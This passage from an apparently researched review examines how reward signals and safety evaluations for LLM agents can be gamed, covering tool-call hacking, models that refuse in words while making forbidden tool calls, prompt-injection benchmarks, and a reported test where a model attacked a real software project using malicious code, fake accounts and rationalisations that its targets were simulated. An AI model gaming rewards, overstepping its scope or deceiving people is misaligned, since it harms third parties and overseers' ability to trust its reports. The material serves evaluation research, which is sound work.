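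Awkward constraints don't explain the fall in quality. They make some loss unavoidable, but the untrained models faced the same constraints. On prompts where the untrained model broke the constraint and the trained model kept it, the rating dropped by 2.05 points.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in models they hadn't trained. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, three LLM judges rated its reply 9.33 on average. When they also required the reply to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFBench's checker gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00. In the OLMo 3 family, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, all three later versions satisfied more constraints but answered requests less well. That training also included other tasks, so these results are weaker evidence about the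 constraint reward than the five controlled comparisons.

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a rough test of whether the reply fits the request. The untrained model calculates how probable each reply would be if the request had no constraint. The program compares this probability with a floor, the figure for the untrained model's own reply to the full prompt, and a ceiling, the figure for its reply to the request without the constraint. A reply that meets the constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its probability falls between the two. A reply above the ceiling earns no bonus, because rewarding probability without a limit taught models to repeat predictable phrases.

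Suppose the floor is −2.0 and the ceiling −1.0, in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). These invented replies all contain exactly five numbers:

| Reply | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare numbers | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| An explanation with five numbers | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated, with five numbers | −0.3 | 0 |

When every reply in a GRPO group meets the constraint and stays below the ceiling, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards. GRPO's normalisation scales up this small difference, so it trains the model towards the explanation as strongly as a larger bonus would.

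With CALIF, average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting point, and constraint satisfaction reached 34.6 percent. Constraint satisfaction rose less than half as much as it had with the plain reward. Some of the plain reward's gain evidently came from replies like the five bare numbers.

### Format and retrieval rewards for search agents

Format matters more directly for an agent that uses tools. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. Its searches run only if it puts the query between the right markers. A malformed query returns nothing, so the agent has to answer without evidence.

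Their reward is the additive one discussed earlier, with the format weight λ at 0.2 for the models of 3 and 14 billion parameters and 0.4 for those of 7 billion. They started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and from instruct models, which have. They also used two training algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions, in percent:

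| Starting model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

The format reward raised accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in four, although Jin and colleagues write that it consistently improves performance. It helped base models in five of six comparisons, by seven points or more in three of them, but helped instruct models in only three of six. This fits their explanation that the reward makes up for weak instruction following, since a model that already formats its queries correctly has little to gain. They found that a very small λ had no effect and a very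 large one led the model to overfit to the format.

A format reward can also discourage tool use. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos and can take actions to look at particular frames. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions. It could safely earn the format reward by answering at once, even with a guess, while any action risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. The developers dropped the format reward. They could do without it because their software already ends a run when an action is malformed, and the model then loses its chance at the accuracy reward.

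Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding successful retrieval. To credit a good search even when the agent misread the result, they gave it an extra 0.1 if its final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the right one. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, from 38.9 to 34.0 percent in the worst case, and rose by 0.3 points in the fourth. Larger bonuses did more harm. They suggest that the answer reward already encourages useful searches, because finding the right passage makes a right answer more likely.

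Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the search engine with one that returned random passages, and the agent quickly learned to stop searching. A reward for correct answers gave it no reason to run searches that didn't help.

### Paying for tool calls

In *VTool-R1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding a model for its tool calls. The model answers questions about charts and tables and can call a tool once to edit the image, for example to draw attention to a column. When they rewarded successful calls, the model learned to make calls that met the criteria for success but added nothing to its reasoning. When they penalised faulty calls, it stopped using the tools. They settled on a reward for the final answer alone, and the model still learned to use the tools.

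The theory would predict both failures, but Wu and colleagues describe them in a single sentence without figures. They don't say how often the problem occurs or whether a smaller bonus would have avoided it, so the result is best read as an experienced developer's warning.

Procedural rewards can depend on whether each step is correct, not just whether it is present. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on the correctness of each reasoning step. Feedback on final answers was enough to reduce wrong answers and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning.

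Such work supports only process rewards that depend on whether a step is right, though developers sometimes cite it in favour of process rewards in general. At the refund desk, a presence check passes once the agent has called the eligibility tool. A grader who judges the correctness of each step would also compare the agent's $80 payment with the $72 that the tool returned, and mark the payment as a mistake.

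### Tool-call hacking

This distinction is difficult to enforce when an agent uses search. If an agent runs a program, the output usually shows whether the program worked. If it retrieves five passages and then writes an answer, the trace doesn't show whether it used them. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the name "tool-call hacking" to cases where an agent earns high reward with well-formed calls and acceptable answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. By this definition, an agent can be hacking even when its answer is right, for example if it ran a search but answered from memory.

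Their training method, also named Proof-of-Use, tries to make that dependence visible. Every retrieved passage gets an identifier. Before the agent reasons about a set of results, it has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they were helpful and list the identifiers of the passages it relies on. The step scores +1 if the statement is well-formed, the cited passages exist, and the answer matches the list (at least one citation for "yes", none for "no"). Otherwise it scores −1. The run's score is the average over its steps.

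So far, this is another procedural check, which an agent could pass by citing passages at random. A second reward therefore changes the evidence and measures whether the verdict changes with it:

reward = s × (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability the model assigns to "yes" given the real passages, and q′ is the probability after the software changes them. If the agent said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic, and s is −1. If the agent said "no", the software replaces one passage with invented text that seems relevant, and s is +1.

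Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's policy, finds a passage about a 10 percent restocking fee on opened goods, and cites it as helpful. The software replaces the passage with one about gift wrapping:

| Agent | Verdict | q | q′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | yes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Says "yes" to anything | yes | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Reads an irrelevant passage, then a relevant one | no | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

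To limit cost, the main experiments test one step per run. A third score covers the final answer. At first it mostly reflects whether the cited passages support the answer, but it gives more weight to whether the answer is correct as the model improves. The total reward is the average of the three scores, or −1 if the basic format is invalid.

The reward is still additive, so a wrong answer produced by careful procedure can outscore a right one. Late in training, a wrong answer with perfect citations and a swap reward of 0.70 scores about (1 + 0.70 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.57. A right answer without search scores about 0.33, because it gets nothing for citations or the swap. This ranking makes sense if the developer wants a research agent that never answers from memory.

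### How well the evidence supports Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues compared their agent, Proof-of-Use, with DeepResearcher, which was trained with only format and answer rewards. They also retrained DeepResearcher with the same search tools as their own agent. According to an LLM judge, Proof-of-Use gave more correct answers than either version on all seven sets of general questions. On HotpotQA, one of the two sets used in its training, it scored 67.2, against 64.3 for the original DeepResearcher and 61.7 for the retrained version. On a stricter measure, based on word overlap with the reference answer, the original DeepResearcher scored slightly higher than Proof-of-Use on two of the seven sets.

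They then tested the agents on biomedical questions with a search tool that neither had used in training. In some runs, they added another tool that was irrelevant to the task:

| Questions | DeepResearcher | With irrelevant tool | Proof-of-Use | With irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 31.8 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| PQArefEval | 42.1 | 37.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |

With the irrelevant tool, DeepResearcher's score on BioASQ fell by 7.1 points and Proof-of-Use's by only 1.7. This result is useful for anyone who deploys an agent with a changing set of tools, but it is ambiguous as evidence of tool-call hacking. An agent that ignored everything its tools returned would lose no points when one of them became useless, so the drop suggests that DeepResearcher's answers depended at least partly on its tools.

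The paper's main sign of hacking is that DeepResearcher came to use a narrower range of tools during training. In the version with more tools, 94.6 percent of calls went to web search and 3.2 percent to the tool that opens web pages. This evidence is indirect, because an agent may rely on one tool that answers most questions and still read every result carefully. An agent could also spread its calls evenly over four tools and ignore the results.

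A direct test would change the results an agent receives and see whether its answers change. Ma and colleagues give one example of this, in which they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They report that this difference held across queries but do not say how often. Their agent had also been given altered evidence throughout its training, which gave it an advantage in this test.

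The swap reward is also incomplete, because it measures the verdict but not the final answer. The refund agent could recognise the passage about the restocking fee as helpful, withdraw that verdict when the passage disappears, and still pay $80. The reward for answer support is meant to cover the step from verdict to answer, but it relies on an LLM judge, and answer correctness replaces it as training goes on. Testing the whole path would require letting the agent continue with the altered evidence and comparing its final answers, which would take much more computation.

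It is also hard to tell which part of the method produced the results. Before reinforcement learning, Proof-of-Use learned from example runs by GPT-5, a much stronger model. That step alone can't explain the results, because a version trained only on the examples scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, well below DeepResearcher. But no baseline combines the GPT-5 examples with ordinary format and answer rewards, a comparison that would show what the citation and swap rewards add. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result, and removing the answer-support score led to frequent collapse.

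Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit from a different design in *Chaining the Evidence*. They break a complex question into simpler facts, and the agent earns credit for identifying each fact, supporting it with a correct citation and linking it to the final answer. Training with both this credit and a reward for the answer worked better than training with the answer reward alone on several search benchmarks. The credit depends on whether the intermediate facts and citations are right, so the reward is closer to the feedback that Uesato and colleagues studied than to a bonus for making calls.

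### Fine-tuning on a compliance score

The largest reported gain comes from Elkoussy and Perez, who used the AgentLTL compliance score as a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short tasks that needed between three and seven tool calls. These are the results before and after training, on their main benchmark and on two smaller sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
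|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Procedures absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the model learned more than particular sequences of tool names. They don't show that rewarding compliance caused the rise in accuracy, because compliance made up only half of the reward. The other half was split equally between the final answer and closeness to a reference trace, so training also rewarded correct answers directly.

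The closeness score is e⁻ᵈ, where d counts the edits needed to turn the agent's calls into the reference calls. A wrong answer in the right format still gets 0.1 for its answer. Take an agent that makes every call correctly and then adds up the results wrongly:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.775

Another agent swaps two calls and still gets the right answer. If its compliance is 0.52, as in the earlier refund example, and d is 2, it earns:

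0.5 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.135 ≈ 0.54

The compliant but wrong run thus gets the higher reward. This did little harm on the benchmark, because a model that has called the right arithmetic tools with the right arguments has almost everything it needs for the answer. Training on procedure therefore has nearly the same effect there as training on answers, which is less true of the refund desk.

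Some of the improvement on the full benchmark may also come simply from learning when to stop, which would raise both scores. The untrained model made about 50 calls per task, often repeating tools without making progress, while the trained model made about nine. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose sharply on the smaller sets, where the number of calls hardly changed.

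Elkoussy and Perez point out that they trained only one model and that the result may not hold for larger ones, which can answer more from memory. Accuracy on one type of task, which combines nested loops with branches, stayed at zero even after training. The paper compares the trained model only with the untrained one. Training the same model on the same 300 tasks with a reward for answers alone would show how much the compliance score contributed.

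## Safety evaluations that score words, steps or consequences

Developers also use automated checks to decide whether a model is safe to release. A check can score what the model writes, which tools it calls, or what has changed by the end of the run. The same run can look safe by one of these measures and dangerous by another.

### Refusals and empty answers

The simplest safety check searches a reply to a harmful request for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It counts a reply that contains one as a refusal and any other reply as compliance.

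Checking for refusal phrases goes wrong in two ways. The check passes a dangerous answer when a model apologises and then gives the harmful help anyway. It can also count a harmless reply as harmful, because the model declined in other words or wrote something useless. For example, someone might use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, to ask for help forging a receipt. If the model answers, "Sure! First, make a receipt that looks real," the check records a successful attack, although nobody could forge anything with that advice.

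*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated graders then in use rated jailbreaks as far more effective than human judges did. The paper attributes this to jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training but also tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but answers badly. The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, separately assesses whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

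*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of grader can still change whether an attack is judged successful. StrongREJECT and JADES, a grader that splits the harmful request into smaller criteria, both performed well on the paper's two datasets. They agreed with people more closely than graders that gave a single overall judgement.

Agents can do harm without writing anything harmful. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes how several agent benchmarks deal with this. Agent-SafetyBench uses a fine-tuned LLM judge. ToolEmu uses one too, which agrees moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.478). AgentHarm scores refusals and completed harm on the same runs but reports them as separate rates.

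Separate rates can hide the worst cases. A model that refuses in 40 percent of runs and completes the harm in 50 percent might do both in none of its runs, or in 40 percent of them. (The example in *Mind the GAP* uses 60 and 80 percent and allows for almost no overlap, but those two rates have to overlap in at least 40 percent of runs.)

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira set out to count the runs in which a model does both. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. In each field, seven scenarios asked for data that the agent wasn't allowed to access, most of them with a jailbreak, and two asked for permitted data. The system prompt was neutral, urged caution, or encouraged tool use. Half of the requests named the tool to call, and the rest described only the goal. This produced 17,420 usable runs.

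One program compared the tool calls with a list of forbidden ones. Another searched the final reply for refusal phrases and for personal data planted in the tool results. These are the results for the forbidden requests under the neutral prompt, in percent of runs:

| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call, but the reply refuses | Forbidden call, and the reply reveals personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
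| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 42 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest gap between words and actions. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3 percent. A check of the text alone would have scored about 35 percent of its runs as safe, but the model avoided forbidden calls in only 16 percent. Claude made a forbidden call in 7.2 percent of the runs where it refused, and the other four models did so in 34.3 to 53.2 percent. Even when the prompt urged caution, 219 runs combined a refusal with a forbidden call, including at least one from every model.

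Some of these agents may have changed their minds rather than said one thing while doing another. The phrase search covers the reply after the last tool call, so an agent could have opened a patient's file, realised that it shouldn't share the contents, and declined. Cartagena and Teixeira consider exploration an unlikely explanation when the agent made only one forbidden call, as in 167 of the 219 runs, but an agent that had second thoughts would also stop after one call. The call was still a mistake, since the tool descriptions included a warning that the tools access sensitive data.

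The figures also combine runs without a guard, runs with a guard that only logged calls, and runs with a guard that blocked forbidden calls. An agent that says "I can't access those records" after a block may be reporting what happened, but the phrase search counts this as a refusal. Blocking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the runs where nothing was blocked, a keyword classifier found refusals or disclaimers alongside the forbidden call in 432 of GPT-5.2's 900 unsafe traces. Disclaimers are weaker than refusals, though, so the true size of the gap remains uncertain.

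An agent that calls no tools automatically passes a check for forbidden calls. Claude made no calls in 74 percent of its runs under the neutral prompt, which accounts for most of its 80 percent score. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11 and 24 percent for all six models. When the prompt encouraged DeepSeek to use tools, its score rose from 21 to 50 percent, mostly because the share of its runs without any tool calls rose from 7 to 35 percent. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't identify why DeepSeek made no calls in more of its runs.

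Whether the guard appears to work also depends on the measure. The blocking guard had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. But with the guard, the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply fell for every model, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt.

Some agents may rely on a guard to decide for them. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and reasoned that it shouldn't help anyone bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The guard blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

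### Required steps and final states

The main score in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use websites, is completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent finished it and broke none of the policies that applied. The agents finished up to 34 percent of tasks, but complied with the policies in fewer than two thirds of those successes. About 70 percent of the violations concerned the user's consent or strict execution of the task.

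All three agents used GPT-4o, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The effect of adding rules is more lasting. Completion under policy fell from 18.2 to 7.1 percent as the number of active policies rose above five. Some decline is unavoidable because a single violation fails the run, as in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

*AgentDojo* (2024), which tests agents against hidden malicious instructions, scores consequences. It compares the final state of the simulated environment with both the user's task and the attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes these checks as fixed functions that test, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred, so the verdict doesn't depend on a language model.

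The refund desk can illustrate what each kind of check misses. Suppose a note hidden in the order record tells the agent to send $500 to a stranger, while the customer is owed $72. Only the second of these replies contains a refusal phrase:

| Run | Refusal phrases | Call to pay the stranger | Completion under policy | Stranger's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note, takes every step, refunds $72 | unsafe | safe | pass | safe |
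| Writes "I can't do that", then sends the $500 | safe | unsafe | fail | unsafe |
| Tries to send the $500, but a guard blocks it | unsafe | unsafe | fail | safe |
| Ignores the note, skips the identity check, refunds $72 | unsafe | safe | fail | safe |
| Asks the customer for more details and stops | unsafe | safe | fail | safe |

The phrase check gets the first two runs backwards. Completion under policy is the only score that separates the first run from the others, but it gives the agent that tried to pay a stranger the same zero as the agent that asked a question. The final balance doesn't distinguish an agent that ignored the attack from one that fell for it but was stopped by a guard. AgentDojo's separate check of the user's task would at least penalise the last agent for leaving the customer without her refund.

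Researchers score AgentDojo in different ways. *SecInfer* (2025) counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the tool that the attacker specified. At the refund desk, honest refunds go through the same payment tool, so this rule would count each one as a successful attack. The strict measure in *Render Before Reading* (2026) requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, so an agent that sent the stranger $50 instead of $500 would count as having resisted.

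*Render Before Reading* also reports the problem of an inactive agent. With the default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack rate of zero, but its traces often showed it putting off financial actions because the instructions were incomplete. The experiments therefore use a prompt that tells the agent it has enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. This makes the attack rate more informative about the defence being tested, but less representative of the agent customers would meet with the default prompt.

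### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model's opinion of an action is easier to test than its conduct, because the tester only has to ask. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how unreliable asking can be. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by telling it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

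Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

In the original run, the model described the people it was attacking as invented characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether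 the test's rules allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample.

When the researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from every sample. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned that the model ever ignored such a section. But the drop also suggests that the model responded more to a stated rule than to facts from which it could have worked out that the attack was wrong.

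Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between the models' answers and their actions in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss these attacks too. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, and that reasoning often came with a claim that the targets were simulated. In one case, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer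 wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the goal of finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

They then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it didn't:

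| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

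Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult. It also sometimes developed and tested attacks without delivering them, which Opus 5.5 did not do. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well go further.

The low rates for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because their outputs much more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's outputs raised this possibility in 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's outputs instead described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so it may behave better or worse on the real internet.

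Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models attacked far less but differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The attack rates and the models' answers to questions can't settle this, because a model that recognises a test could do well on both.

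### When harm is rare, late or unsafe to test

A check of consequences would probably pass the AISI incident, because the maintainer never accepted the code and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A check of steps would fail the run as soon as the model created a fake account. Safety testers often have to check steps because they can't observe the outcome or shouldn't allow it to happen.

Harm may be too rare to appear in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like four already known, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. The search found the same four and no others of similar severity. A first scan for signs of internet access passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review, so most of the 481 million gave the model little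 opportunity to cause this kind of harm. Even so, a developer who tested a few thousand runs could easily have seen no such case.

Scoring steps can reveal a problem in fewer runs than scoring consequences. If an agent causes serious harm in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. If the same agent skips a required approval in 5 percent of runs, a test of 100 runs will almost certainly reveal it. But the skipped approval is useful evidence only if approvals prevent the harm, which the test can't establish.

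Harm can also go unnoticed at first. An impostor who knows an order number may collect $72 today, and the shop may learn of it only when the real customer complains weeks later. As soon as the run ends, the trace shows that the agent never checked the impostor's identity.

Some outcomes are too unsafe to produce in a test. AISI's test reached real people because it used the real internet, and Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. Simulations protect outsiders, but the model may notice the simulation, as with GPT-6 Astra. A partial solution is to require the agent to get permission before contacting an outsider. The tester can score whether the agent asks, then withhold permission so that the contact never happens.

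Rules alone aren't enough, because an agent may break one that blocks its goal. In some of AISI's challenges, a configuration error put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route anyway in 7 of 10 runs with this restriction. A check of the steps would have correctly recorded those violations, but an agent that obeyed the restriction could not have completed the task.

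An approval step can also be corrupted. The maintainer's review was such a step, and it kept the malicious code out. But the fake accounts were meant to get the maintainer's approval by deception. If the pressure had succeeded, a check that looked only for a reviewer's approval would have passed the run.

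## Field evidence from compliance audits and expert reviews

Businesses rely heavily on recorded approvals to prove that they are trustworthy. A company that wants to handle another firm's data usually has to produce records of reviews, tests and sign-offs, and it can now buy software that collects them. Auditors, regulators and other experts sometimes examine the work behind these records.

### What a security audit can establish

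SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes its controls, meaning the measures it takes against risks such as a data leak, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are in place and suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

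Suppose the shop with the refund desk starts handling refunds for other retailers and needs a Type 2 report. It has two controls. The shop disables the account of any employee who leaves within a day, and a supervisor reviews 25 refunds a month and corrects any mistakes. A compliance platform typically collects the evidence in four steps:

1. It connects to the shop's cloud provider, staff directory, personnel records and ticket tracker.
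2. It links each control to a test, such as comparing departure dates with the dates on which accounts were closed.
3. It runs the tests on a schedule, stores each result with a timestamp and flags failures.
4. It passes the evidence to the auditor, who examines it, asks for more where necessary and writes the opinion.

This works well for the closed accounts. A disabled account is the result the control is supposed to produce, so the test is nearly a substantive check, and it can cover every leaver where a human auditor might look at a sample. For the supervisor's review, the platform sees only that someone closed a ticket called "March refund review". Three different claims about that control need different evidence:

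| Claim | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | A written policy that names the reviewer | Nobody does the reviews |
| The control operated | Twelve closed tickets, one a month | The supervisor closed them without looking at the refunds |
| The control reduced risk | Fewer wrong refunds than there would have been without it | Something else caused the improvement |

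An auditor can test the second claim more rigorously by recalculating some of the reviewed refunds. The tickets can also provide evidence. At the 13 percent error rate from the earlier example, about three of every 25 refunds would be wrong, so if a year of reviews shows no corrections, the supervisor may not be checking the amounts. The third claim goes beyond what a SOC 2 opinion covers, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the control.

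Many companies seem to have trouble showing that their AI controls work. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal audit often finds errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. According to O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, only 27 percent actually are. The 27 percent figure depends on what counts as ready, but companies' own assessments are evidently a poor guide.

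### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells compliance automation. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The American Bazaar quotes the accusation that Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". It also quotes a claim that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and told clients they were fully compliant while skipping major requirements.

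Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc., it attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

That reply is partly reasonable. Two small software companies with the same cloud provider and controls could easily end up with nearly identical reports, so similarity is weak evidence of fraud. But a template wouldn't explain the minutes of a meeting that nobody held, and an investigator could check that allegation by asking the people listed as present.

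If the allegations are true, Delve's customers had records of steps that never happened, whereas the overpaying agent took every required step. A program that checks whether the evidence folder contains board minutes can't distinguish real minutes from fabricated ones. The auditor is supposed to do that, so the claim about rubber-stamping matters as much as the claim about fabrication. IANS points out that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, have announced that they are moving to rival platforms.

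### Agents that vouch for controls

A platform's ordinary tests follow fixed rules. An AI agent can also read a ticket, judge whether it documents a real review, and write the statement that the control operated. This extends automation to controls that no simple rule can test, but the agent may accept a document because it has the right headings, or report a check it didn't make. In the TechRadar opinion piece *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who’s attesting the agent?*, Kashyap (2026) argues that AI makes it necessary to replace "compliance-driven security theatre" with security governance.

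An agent's assessment of its own work is the weakest evidence, because the agent may repeat its mistakes, as GPT-5 might have when it judged its own transcripts. A log from a runtime guard is better evidence that a step occurred, provided the agent can't edit the log.

Regulators have received AI-written compliance documents that look complete but contain errors or omissions. After an inspection, a drug company has to respond to each deficiency the inspectors found. According to ECA Academy's *How to (not) use AI for GxP Inspection Responses*, the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, has found that some responses written with AI cite MHRA guidance that doesn't exist and apply the wrong regulations. One response ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the deficiencies. In another case, the regulator needed over 20 hours to review and reply, up from around 4. These are individual examples,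 so they don't indicate how common the problem is. But they do show that the extra work falls on the regulator, since a company can generate 90 pages with little effort and an expert still has to read them.

### Symbolic compliance before AI

Sociologists studied similar gaps long before language models. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how 346 US organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned employment discrimination but left employers wide latitude to decide what compliance meant. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which were visible symbols of compliance but could exist without much change in whom the organisation hired or promoted.

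Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two ways a rule can fail. An organisation may adopt the rule and not follow it, as when a supervisor closes review tickets unread. Or it may follow the rule faithfully although the rule does little for the goal, as when a supervisor confirms that every refund has an order number but never looks at the amount. Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind of failure is becoming more common, partly because outside scrutiny makes it harder to ignore a rule openly.

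Procedural compliance and substantive correctness are hard to tell apart from records, as a study of surgical checklists shows. In an earlier study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after surgical teams began using a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. Across more than 200,000 procedures, the adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

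In an editorial in the same journal, the surgeon Lucian Leape replied that the likely reason was that staff hadn't really used the checklist. Ticking a box doesn't reduce complications unless staff do what it describes. The hospitals reported their own compliance, so the study can't show whether the checklist was ineffective or staff didn't follow it. It also can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, because its margin of error includes a reduction of up to 20 percent in the odds of death.

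### A survey about skipped checks

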